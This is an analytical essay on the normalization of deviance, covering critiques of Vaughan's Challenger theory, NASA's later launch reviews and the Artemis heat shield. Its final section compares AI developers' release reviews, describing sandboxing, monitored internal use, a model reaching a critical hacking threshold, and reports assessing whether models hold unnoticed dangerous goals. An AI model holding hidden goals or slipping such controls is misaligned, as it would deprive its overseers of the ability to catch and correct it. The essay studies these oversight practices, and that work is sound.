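The Board's chapter is not an independent test of the theory, because Vaughan wrote it and her colleagues had read her book. But it does rest on new evidence. Vaughan had worked from the Challenger files and could not have known what NASA would write about foam ten years later. The Board could have found that managers had hidden the problem or broken the rules on anomalies, but it mostly found official decisions that had been openly recorded.

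### Other industries

Researchers have since applied the concept far beyond spaceflight. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examined 33 studies from high-risk industries for common themes. Production pressure and culture recurred, as Vaughan would have expected, along with a lack of negative consequences when people departed from a standard. The reviewers combined these themes into a preliminary framework and recommended that future work test it on primary data.

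The review could show that writers in different industries describe the process in similar terms, but not how common the process is or how much each factor contributes. The studies it collected had already applied the concept, so they were likely to use similar terms. To measure the effect of production pressure, researchers would also need to study organizations that worked under the same pressure and kept to their standards.

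A difference in definition also limits how well the review applies to NASA. In an earlier version, *A Qualitative Systematic Review on the Application of the Normalisation of Deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2021) described people who become less sensitive to risk as they repeatedly depart from standard operating procedure without harm. That description fits a nurse who skips a check better than it fits Mulloy, who handled the O-rings as he thought the procedure required. Evidence about skipped checks may not carry over to reviews that everyone attends and signs. A research group at the University of Aberdeen that studies the energy industry says there is still little comprehensive work on why and how normalization develops.

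Vaughan herself studied a contrasting case, air traffic control, for her 2021 book *Dead Reckoning*. Vaughan (2024) lists it as her "negative case", an organization that mostly gets things right. A single contrasting case cannot settle which of the three parts of her explanation matters most, but it allows a comparison that a collection of failures cannot provide.

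## Competing explanations and criticism of Vaughan

Diane Vaughan argues that people at NASA made a disastrous decision by following their own rules and norms. Investigators, participants and other scholars have explained the same record differently. They disagree mainly about what the managers knew and who had the power to decide otherwise.

### Failed communication or bad engineering

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the people who approved the launch lacked crucial information and would almost certainly have waited if they had known all the facts. This explains the decision on the night before the launch well, since neither Jesse Moore nor Arnold Aldrich had heard of Thiokol's objections.

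The House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986), which followed ten hearings with 60 witnesses. The committee accepted that Marshall should have passed on the warning about the cold, but thought the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top managers at NASA and its contractors. Managers at every level had heard about the joint, yet nobody proposed grounding the fleet. The committee also found that NASA's internal communications carried too much information, with so little sorting that recipients struggled to see what mattered.

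The committee's account better fits the events of August 1985, when headquarters received a detailed briefing on the seals and kept flying. Marshall's official history, *The Challenger Accident*, also rejects the Commission's explanation. It argues that Marshall's managers sincerely thought the joint was safe and told their superiors so. Robert Crippen, an astronaut who attended the Level I review after mission 51-C, recalled that Marshall had not presented the damage as "that much of a big deal". Roger Boisjoly recalled that Lawrence Mulloy had objected to statements in Thiokol's original charts that temperature affected the joints. If so, the warning about cold was weakened before it reached senior officials partly because Mulloy, who had to pass it on, did not believe it, and another reporting channel run by him would not have helped.

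NASA published this history, which is too generous in concluding that the managers "could not have prevented" the accident. They believed the joint was safe, but they could have ordered tests to check.

The House committee's account does not explain why capable engineers misjudged the joint for so long. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA preferred engineering judgment to probabilities, so it had not collected the statistical data that might have exposed the error. Vaughan adds that each judgment became the starting point for the next. Her theory is compatible with the committee's account on this point, but the two conflict over whether managers broke the rules. The committee found that Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's Shuttle projects office, "may have violated" NASA's directive on readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference to headquarters. Vaughan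 concluded that the managers had broken no rules.

### Whether managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule

The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that NASA had put schedules and costs ahead of flight safety. It admitted that Congress and the committee itself had added to the pressure for 24 flights a year. Some participants and commentators go further and accuse the managers of knowingly putting the launch first.

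Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, described the company's commercial position in his 2009 memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*. NASA was considering a second supplier for the motors and had delayed signing a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. The philosopher Daniel Little, discussing the book in Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), concluded that executives at NASA and Thiokol put business interests ahead of safety. He argued that this judgment did not rely on hindsight, because the engineers had had specific evidence of the danger for at least a year.

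Little also wrote that the engineers apparently had no significant disagreement or uncertainty. That is roughly true of the night before the launch, but not of the preceding year, when Thiokol called the condition acceptable in its presentations. Boisjoly himself had accepted flights in normal weather.

Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol opponent of the launch, said decades later that NASA "had their mind set on going up", according to *Speaking Truth to Power* in The Hedgehog Review. *Selfishness Played a Role in the Shuttle Disaster*, a 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, interpreted George Hardy's remark that he was "appalled" as a signal to Thiokol not to make its objection official. Hardy might equally have said it because he thought the analysis was poor.

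Vaughan replied in her book that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, had not accused anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules to meet the schedule. The contract described in McDonald's later memoir is evidence of a motive but does not show what the managers believed. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan also argued that researchers had seldom tested the idea of managers as "amoral calculators". She cited a review that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies.

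In that article Vaughan agreed that concern about cost and schedule kept the booster group from halting flights long enough to run more tests. She and McDonald's side therefore disagree about whether anyone recognized that trade-off at the time.

The sociologist Peter Meiksins found most of Vaughan's book persuasive but thought her case against wrongdoing went too far. In his *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) wrote that this case too often amounted to showing that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". A manager can follow a procedure correctly and still use it to hide a doubt. Meiksins saw no clear evidence that anyone had done so, but he noted that Vaughan had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than they appeared. The "HELP!" that opened Ebeling's October 1985 report gives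 his suspicion some support.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought Vaughan underrated the role of power. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* (1984), he objected that her emphasis on culture obscured the people who set the schedule and could overrule the engineers. The book had presented his theory that some complex, tightly linked systems will inevitably suffer accidents, because small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. He did not count Challenger among these accidents, since engineers had long known about the weak joint and had warned of it.

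The night before the Challenger launch supports Perrow's emphasis on power, since four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation not to launch and no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Meiksins thought the hierarchy between customer and contractor also mattered, because Thiokol seemed willing to voice its concerns only after NASA asked, and NASA then responded aggressively. But power explains less about 1984 and early 1985, when managers did not need to overrule the engineers, who were themselves writing the case for flying. Vaughan could also answer that she traced the pressure to Congress, the White House and NASA's top administrators.

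### Group pressure and past success

Before Vaughan's book, social scientists often explained the launch as groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced this term in the 1970s for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. According to the magazine Astronomy, researchers matched Janis's symptoms of groupthink to Challenger. In their account, NASA was overconfident because it had never lost a crew in flight, and its staff could stereotype the engineers who objected as outsiders because they worked for another firm.

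The record contains some symptoms of groupthink. Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and in 2003 Rodney Rocha wrote a protest about Columbia that he did not send. But the 34 people on the Challenger call were in three states and argued for much of the evening, so they were hardly a close-knit group anxious to agree. Marshall had also deferred to Thiokol on solid rockets for years, so it had not usually treated the company as an outsider to ignore. Groupthink also cannot easily explain a judgment that lasted for years while the people at the reviews changed.

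The management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken gave past success a larger role in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that each success makes the next one seem more likely. Managers then trim margins that look excessive, and engineers keep adjusting the design, until something fails. After the early flights, for example, NASA introduced a lighter motor case and a motor with higher internal pressure, and it let its safety staff shrink. The House Committee on Science and Technology wrote that it too had perhaps taken successful flights as proof that all the planning behind them was sound.

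This explains better than Vaughan's theory why NASA kept altering a booster it did not fully understand, but it fits the O-rings less well. Nobody chose to let them burn to save money, and by August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall were proposing thicker rings and a new joint. Their confidence came from calculations and laboratory tests as well as the run of safe landings.

### Two kinds of error and ordinary uncertainty

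The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann looked for the cause in the structure of the reviews. His *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public agencies. A space agency can err by launching when it should wait or by waiting when it should launch, and a structure that reduces one error tends to increase the other.

In a hypothetical example, three independent reviewers each miss a danger 20 percent of the time and object to a safe flight 10 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the launch, 0.8 percent of dangerous flights launch (0.2³) and the reviewers wrongly delay 27 percent of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If one approval is enough to launch, 49 percent of dangerous flights launch (1 − 0.8³) and the reviewers wrongly delay 0.1 percent of safe ones (0.1³).

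NASA formally used the stricter arrangement, because each level had to certify the flight. The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but the higher levels worked from summaries that the lower levels had prepared. If the second and third reviewers miss whatever the first one misses, dangerous flights get through 20 percent of the time again.

Heimann's approach also helps explain why an agency under pressure might become more willing to launch, because delays are visible immediately while most risky launches succeed. His approach does not explain how the booster group came to think that damaged seals were safe.

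The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch doubted the usual story of truthful engineers and reckless managers. In *The naked launch* (2009), they treated the dispute as ordinary engineering uncertainty, in which competent people interpret incomplete data differently. The evidence on the night before launch was mixed, since a warm-weather flight had also come back with soot behind its primary O-rings. Vaughan largely agrees, writing that engineers who work on unprecedented technology take uncertainty and improvised rules for granted.

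Every Shuttle launch involved some uncertainty, so ordinary uncertainty does not explain why the doubt about this launch counted in favor of flying, when Thiokol had no data on the joint in such cold.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Some critics say that any account of the accident, including Vaughan's, condemns the participants for an outcome they could not foresee. *Spacemen behaving badly*, a review in Times Higher Education, agreed that the launch was a mistake, judging by its outcome, but the reviewer could not see what the participants should have done to avoid the accusation. The reviewer pointed out that large engineering works have always depended on learning from failures, including collapsed bridges, cathedrals and dams.

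Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing each decision as it looked at the time, but the word "deviance" still expresses an outsider's judgment. However, NASA's own standards predated the accidents, so an observer in 1984 could have seen that burned O-rings and damaging debris departed from them, though not how dangerous the departures were.

A more serious problem is that Vaughan and the Columbia investigators started with disasters and looked back for the decisions that preceded them. NASA accepted many other faults, and in 1986 the House Committee on Science and Technology was concerned about numerous recurring hardware problems that the agency had not corrected or did not fully understand. A monitor that warned whenever NASA was accepting prohibited damage would have given the same warning before Columbia's last flight as before each of the 87 safe flights between the accidents.

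Normalization may therefore explain how NASA came to accept a danger and still not help anyone predict which accepted fault will kill a crew. Columbia does not solve this problem, because researchers also chose that case after a disaster. A better test would be to list accepted anomalies in many programs before anyone knows the outcomes, and then compare the harmless ones with the fatal ones.

### The turbine blades NASA kept flying

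The Shuttle's main engines offer such a comparison. Blades in the high-pressure turbopumps cracked repeatedly, and NASA accepted the cracks and kept flying. The House Committee on Science and Technology doubted that the engine had adequate safety margins and urged NASA to consider banning thrust above 104 percent except in emergencies. Richard Feynman had found that NASA justified its time limit for the blades selectively. An observer in 1986 could reasonably have expected the engines to cause the next disaster.

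NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and never lost one to a main engine failure. That record alone does not prove that the decision was right, since 135 flights without such a loss are compatible with a risk of up to 2.2 percent per flight. NASA also kept working on the engines and introduced a redesigned fuel pump in 2001.

The better argument for accepting the cracks, which NASA made, is that they grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Unlike with an O-ring, inspectors therefore had a chance to discover a mistaken estimate before anyone died.

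Some definitions of normalization do not make this distinction. Training slides from NASA (2021) define normalization as the process by which people accept hardware "that does not meet design intent" as normal. The cracked blades and the O-rings both fit that definition.

Accepting an anomaly is easier to defend as learning if engineers understand the cause, state in advance what damage would prove them wrong, and stop if they find it. The reason to stop, Feynman wrote, is that equipment behaving in an unexpected way that nobody fully understands may depart even further from its design the next time.

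By this test, Thiokol's 1984 argument was at least partly respectable, because it included a cause and a numerical limit. The argument weakened in January 1985, when 51-C suffered damage that the model did not cover. It failed that summer, when the program kept flying after the nozzle ring from 51-B had exceeded the limit. The clearest error therefore came after the first acceptance of erosion, about seven months before the Challenger launch.

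### Individual responsibility

The philosopher Robert Allinson objected in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998) that Vaughan's explanation lets individuals escape blame. He argued that the word "mistake" suggests a harmless slip and hides a series of choices. According to him, NASA selected Thiokol's booster although its engineering ranked last among four proposals and Lockheed's ranked first. He also pointed to Vaughan's own evidence that top officials had deliberately weakened the safety system. He wrote that following the rules was no excuse because an emergency can require people to break them.

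Allinson interprets Vaughan as saying that the accident was inevitable. He has some basis for this, since Vaughan's preface refers to the "relentless inevitability of mistake in organizations". But she also called punishment, forced resignation and ethics training "appropriate strategies", though incomplete ones.

Allinson points out that nobody told the astronauts about the engineers' warnings, a criticism that holds whichever explanation is right. Even if every manager sincerely considered the risk acceptable, they were accepting it for seven people who did not know about it.

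Even if a decision is explained by its social setting, particular acts can still be criticized. Reinartz could have followed his deputy's advice to alert Aldrich, and Mulloy could have mentioned the seals when he telephoned Aldrich about the parachutes. Boisjoly and his co-authors attributed the accident to interconnected decisions, practices and organizational structures, but still called for an ethical analysis of what individuals and companies did. Ebeling, who had opposed the launch, blamed himself for not doing more, according to The Hedgehog Review.

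### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Many of these explanations can be true together, but they predict different things that a researcher could look for.

| Observable fact | Explanation it would favor | Evidence from NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Managers privately rate the risk much higher than the papers they sign | A knowing trade of safety for schedule | Linda Ham's 2003 e-mail called the foam rationale "lousy", but she had not questioned it at the review |
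| Senior managers stop flying once they have the full facts | Failed communication | They kept flying after the August 1985 briefing, although it barely mentioned cold |
| People object when asked alone but agree in the meeting | Groupthink | Rocha withheld his e-mail, but Boisjoly argued openly |
| Margins shrink after safe flights without new analysis | Fine-tuning | NASA cut safety staff after declaring the Shuttle operational |
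| Similar damage gets a weaker label when the schedule is tight | Power and production pressure | The foam loss on STS-112 got a weaker label, but managers had also accepted earlier losses |
| Reviewers with their own data stop more flights, including safe ones | Heimann's two errors | NASA's higher reviews relied on summaries from below |
| Qualified outsiders with no stake in the launch disagree about the same data | Ordinary engineering uncertainty | Nobody consulted such a group before the launch |

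Vaughan's theory predicts that reviewers will examine the same damage less closely once somebody has officially accepted it, even if the schedule is relaxed and new people take over. A fair test would include anomalies that reviewers accepted in programs that never had an accident.

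## Whether NASA's reforms changed its launch decisions

NASA changed its hardware, organization and reviews after each Shuttle accident. Safe flights alone are weak evidence that these reforms worked. NASA's later decisions about whether to fly with a known fault are better evidence.

### The safety office of 1986

After Challenger, engineers redesigned the booster's field joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters and a lip that kept the joint from opening. The Presidential Commission also wanted a headquarters safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. Administrator James Fletcher created the office in July 1986. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head never received that authority, and that safety staff at the field centers still depended for their funding on the programs they checked.

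In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It recommended that NASA fund safety work centrally, but NASA never did. During the 1990s NASA transferred most Shuttle operations to a single contractor and cut the number of mandatory government inspections by more than half. A review team that NASA convened in 1999 warned that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

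By 2003, one manager at Johnson held four safety roles across the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters. He also organized the safety assessment before each flight readiness review, so headquarters relied on him for an independent assessment of work he was responsible for. The Critical Items List had grown to 4,222 entries rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, which the Board took as a sign that NASA was not aggressively monitoring changes in risk.

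Staff from NASA's safety office attended the reviews before Columbia's last flight but did not press the foam problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the remedy proposed after Challenger was right in principle but that NASA had not carried it out.

The Board offered the Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programs as models. In these programs, the people who own a technical requirement are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and a submarine program manager cannot relax a requirement without the owners' approval. The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The independent checks may explain some of the gap, but the Board did not adjust for differences between the rockets. It also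 chose organizations with good records, so it could not show how often others with the same structure fail.

### Return to flight

After Columbia, NASA removed the bipod ramps and added a sensor boom to the Shuttle for inspecting its heat shield in orbit. It gave technical authority separate from the programs to its chief engineer, a post it had abolished in 1986 and later restored. It also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers could examine a program's work without reporting to its managers.

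An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, checked NASA's work on the Board's 15 recommendations for resuming flights. Seven of its members added their own observations, written before the next launch. In these, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, called the improvements "real, and often significant" but described habits that had survived the accident:

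- The program had treated the ability to repair the heat shield in orbit as mandatory. When it became clear that this would not be ready, managers decided that STS-114 could fly without it.
- In February 2005 a senior manager told a certification review that "Items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody at the table objected.
- The tank project listed its unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document", explaining that this would avoid the need for waivers.
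- Managers accepted the risk of ice hitting doors on the orbiter's underside because earlier flights had suffered no critical damage there.

The new safety center also had limited influence at first. Ralph Roe, who led it, formally asked the program to pause so that his staff could evaluate its new debris models, but the program ignored him. The center later carried out limited reviews.

Crippen and colleagues blamed many of these problems on the schedule. NASA reset the STS-114 launch date more than a dozen times, often to a date only a few months away. Engineers said they would have chosen different solutions if they had known the fleet would be grounded for two years. They selected the sensors for the boom before anyone had determined how small a hole the sensors had to detect. On openness, the members concluded that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening".

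When Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off the external tank but missed the orbiter. It came from the air-load ramp, a long strip of foam that shielded pipes and cables from the airflow. Some officials had called the modified tank the "safest ever", or even "fixed", although NASA had not measured how dangerous the old one was.

NASA was better at detecting problems than at preventing them. Cameras recorded the foam loss, and inspection in orbit revealed two strips of filler protruding between the heat tiles, which an astronaut pulled out on a spacewalk. During Columbia's flight, managers had not obtained a photograph of the wing.

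### The vote on STS-121

NASA removed the air-load ramps before the next flight, STS-121. Wayne Hale, who had sought pictures of Columbia in 2003, was by then managing the Shuttle program. He called the removal the largest structural change to the launch system since the first flight, according to *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight*.

The greatest remaining concern was the ice-frost ramps, the foam around 37 brackets on the tank. Engineers had found the same kind of cracks beneath this foam that had caused the foam loss on STS-114. They designed a new ramp, but Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little. Managers therefore kept the old ramps for STS-121 and the next few flights.

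The largest piece of foam known to have come off one of these ramps weighed 0.09 pounds. Models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage, and engineers could not rule out larger ones. They rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning that they expected foam from the ramps to cause such damage over about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no Shuttle had ever flown with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

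The two-day flight readiness review ended on 17 June 2006. Bryan O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go". Each crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate. According to Harwood (2006), *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and O'Connor gave the same reason. Both added that they would not appeal the decision to fly.

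NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) describes further objections from a Marshall review panel and from a propulsion engineering group drawn from three centers, which warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". But the project office responsible for the tank voted to fly, provided that NASA redesigned the ramps as soon as it could. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, said engineers had disagreed with one another, so the dispute was not simply between engineers and managers.

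Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, attended the STS-121 flight readiness review and decided to launch. He and the other managers explained why at a press conference, which SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) reproduces. Some of his reasons were stronger than others.

Griffin rejected the word "probable" because 114 flights with these ramps had produced no such loss. This was weak evidence, since even if the ramps had a 50 percent chance of destroying an orbiter within 100 flights, the program would have had about a 45 percent chance of completing 114 without a loss. He also argued that the models overstated the danger because they predicted more trouble than had occurred in flight. Gerstenmaier admitted that nobody could explain the difference. He thought something in the physics was protecting the foam, "but we don't know what that is".

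The case against delay was stronger. A hurried redesign could be worse than the existing design, as wind tunnel tests had just shown, and cameras on the flight might show how the foam failed. Griffin also wanted to avoid cramming space station flights into the last years before the Shuttle's retirement in 2010. He called this "programmatic risk" and said that weighing it was his job, whereas O'Connor and Scolese had to judge that particular flight.

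### The station as a refuge

Griffin said he would have had to think harder about launching a crew without a refuge. Foam damage would not stop the Shuttle from reaching orbit, so the astronauts could inspect the heat shield, attempt a repair or wait on the International Space Station. Managers estimated that the station could support everyone for about 82 days. They also estimated that Atlantis could launch 41 days after they called for it, which they expected to do by about the tenth day of the flight.

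This option allowed O'Connor and Scolese to oppose the launch without trying to block it. In their 2006 *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, they said they wanted the ramps redesigned first but did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return.

Griffin overstated his case when he said he was risking the vehicle and not the crew. Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have flown with the same ramps because NASA had no time to change them. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had to expose a second crew to the same hazard, which O'Connor agreed would be a tough call. The rescue plan also depended on inspectors finding the damage.

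### An override in the open

The decision was made at a higher level than Lawrence Mulloy's decisions about the O-rings in 1985. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and lifted it himself for six flights without telling his superiors in Houston and Washington. Hale said the ramps were too great a risk for a program manager to accept alone, and he sent the decision upward. O'Connor voted no-go partly to ensure that it reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

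In 1985 reviewers at headquarters saw phrases such as "acceptable risk" and "closed". In 2006 the hazard kept its worst rating even though Griffin disagreed with it, and he had to explain in public why he would fly anyway. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. The safe haven also protected the crew if the foam analysis was wrong. The 1985 case for flying had no such protection because it relied on a backup ring that might fail along with the first.

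Managers still relied on flight history and flew hardware they wanted to replace. Gerstenmaier showed reporters pictures of earlier foam losses and told them not to be surprised by similar ones, which resembles Mulloy's appeal to the experience base. But NASA had stated in advance roughly how large a piece it expected and had limited its acceptance to a few flights while engineers worked on a new ramp.

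O'Connor and Scolese could object independently but could not veto a launch. In 2002 a task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to the flight certificate, so that it could stop any launch. Under that rule, O'Connor's vote might have stopped Discovery's launch, although he might also have approved the flight once Griffin had accepted the risk.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Its safe return is weak evidence about who was right, because even the engineers who called the hazard unacceptable expected most flights to survive it.

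### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a similar problem with Orion, the capsule for its Artemis missions to the Moon. Orion's heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away gradually during reentry. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in late 2022, charred material had broken off the shield in more than 100 places, sometimes to a depth of over an inch.

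The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also reported unexpected melting and erosion of the bolts that had joined Orion to its service module. NASA modified the bolts and added protective material around them. Engineers were considering a new design for the heat shield or a different path through the atmosphere.

Engineers removed about 200 samples from the shield, and NASA traced the damage to gas trapped inside the Avcoat. NASA's ground tests had used higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. The lower rates in flight slowed the formation of char while gas kept building up beneath it, until the pressure cracked the material. On Artemis I, Orion had also dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and entered again, which gave the gas more time to build up.

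National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that some parts of the Artemis I shield were more permeable, so gas could escape, and that these parts did not lose char in the same way. This is better evidence for this explanation than a comparison of separate flights, because both kinds of Avcoat went through the same reentry. An independent review team also took part in the investigation, according to David's *The Artemis 1 moon mission had a heat shield issue*.

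NASA considered replacing the heat shield for Artemis II but kept it and chose a steeper entry angle, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. The change reduced the distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, leaving fewer places to land if the weather turned bad.

Some engineers and former astronauts objected to flying people with this shield. SlashGear's *NASA's Next Manned Moon Rocket May Have One Major, Dangerous Flaw* reports that Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on NASA's investigation, called the shield "deviant". NASA replied that a crew aboard Artemis I would have been safe. That was reassuring, but it was evidence from only one reentry. The Artemis II crew could not wait on a space station for rescue, so their safety depended on the analysis being right.

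Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April 2026. Inspectors found about nine places where char had broken off the heat shield, according to an Ars Technica article reposted in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* (2026). In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis confirmed the shield had performed as expected.

This result is more informative than a safe landing alone because, if trapped gas caused the damage, a shorter reentry should have reduced it, and it did. But the flight did not show that the old shield could safely repeat the Artemis I path. NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III onward and to recover much of the lost range, so the new shield will need its own evidence.

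Susan Helms, one of the seven who criticized NASA in 2005, now chairs its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. At the panel's meeting after Artemis II, she praised NASA's new leadership for changing the agency's culture, referring mainly to the decision to classify a troubled 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a serious mishap. NASA had previously been reluctant to do so.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

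NASA flew 22 Shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another orbiter. If the risk had stayed at its earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 percent. The table therefore shows what happened when a problem tested each remedy.

| Remedy | Later evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt booster joint | No joint destroyed a Shuttle in the next 110 flights | A safe record, plus a design change aimed at the known cause |
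| Safety office of 1986 | Safety staff did not press the foam problem before Columbia | Evidence against it, as NASA set it up |
| Tank changes before STS-114 | A one-pound piece of foam came off on the next flight | Evidence that they were incomplete |
| Inspection in orbit | Found the protruding filler on STS-114 | Direct evidence that it could find some faults |
| Rescue by a second Shuttle | NASA never needed it | Plans and preparation only |
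| Recorded dissent | Objections to STS-121 reached the administrator, who launched | Direct evidence that warnings traveled upward |
| Steeper Artemis reentry | About nine damaged places instead of more than 100 | Direct evidence, from one flight |

Dissent did not stop STS-121, but a later readiness review gave some evidence that unresolved engineering doubts could delay a launch. In November 2008 a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas broke during STS-126. On 20 February 2009 the readiness review for STS-119 ended without approval, because engineers could not yet show that another break would be harmless. The Shuttle launched on 15 March, after more tests and another review.

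The valve failure was new, however, and NASA had grounded Shuttles over new faults before Columbia. A harder test of the reforms would be an anomaly that reviewers had already accepted, as they had with foam and O-ring damage, on a flight with a deadline and no rescue plan.

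## Release decisions at AI developers compared with launch approval

Companies that build the most capable AI systems also have to decide before each release whether to accept its known dangers. They write the rules for this decision and judge whether they have met them. Some researchers argue that these companies are gradually accepting more risk, as NASA did, and the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 offer evidence for and against this view.

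### How a model gets approved

OpenAI's rules come closest to NASA's launch procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff test new models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as hacking, and compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI may release a High model only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

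The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the safeguards and can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leaders then accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The group's position is much like that of Bryan O'Connor and Chris Scolese before STS-121, who could object to the launch but not stop it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, divides AI development and release into three stages, with a safety review before each. During research, the company confines a model to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). It then lets its own staff use the model under close monitoring, and finally gives customers access. A Shuttle endangered its crew only in flight, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so a review just before public release would come too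 late to prevent it.

GPT-6 Astra went through these steps in 2026. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers, according to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking capabilities.

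Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to work in a similar way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set required protections for each level of capability. Since February 2026 the company has relied mainly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals, and on Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, in April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

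A Risk Report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment, meaning dangerous goals that nobody had noticed. One of its four supporting claims was that experience with earlier Anthropic models supported this conclusion. Jerry Smelser made the same kind of argument about the Shuttle's foam in October 2002. But Anthropic also relied on experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it had trained the models and direct tests of their behavior. It judged that two of these lines of evidence showed only that the danger was "somewhat unlikely".

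Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety case review before the company launches a model that reaches one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigor of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

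Contractors certified their shuttle hardware to NASA, which could refuse it. An AI developer both builds the model and decides whether to release it, and it usually chooses its own reviewers.

### Four mechanisms of drift

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers could complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster, as NASA did in Diane Vaughan's account. It illustrates four mechanisms from earlier research with Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, then looks for the same mechanisms in the AI industry.

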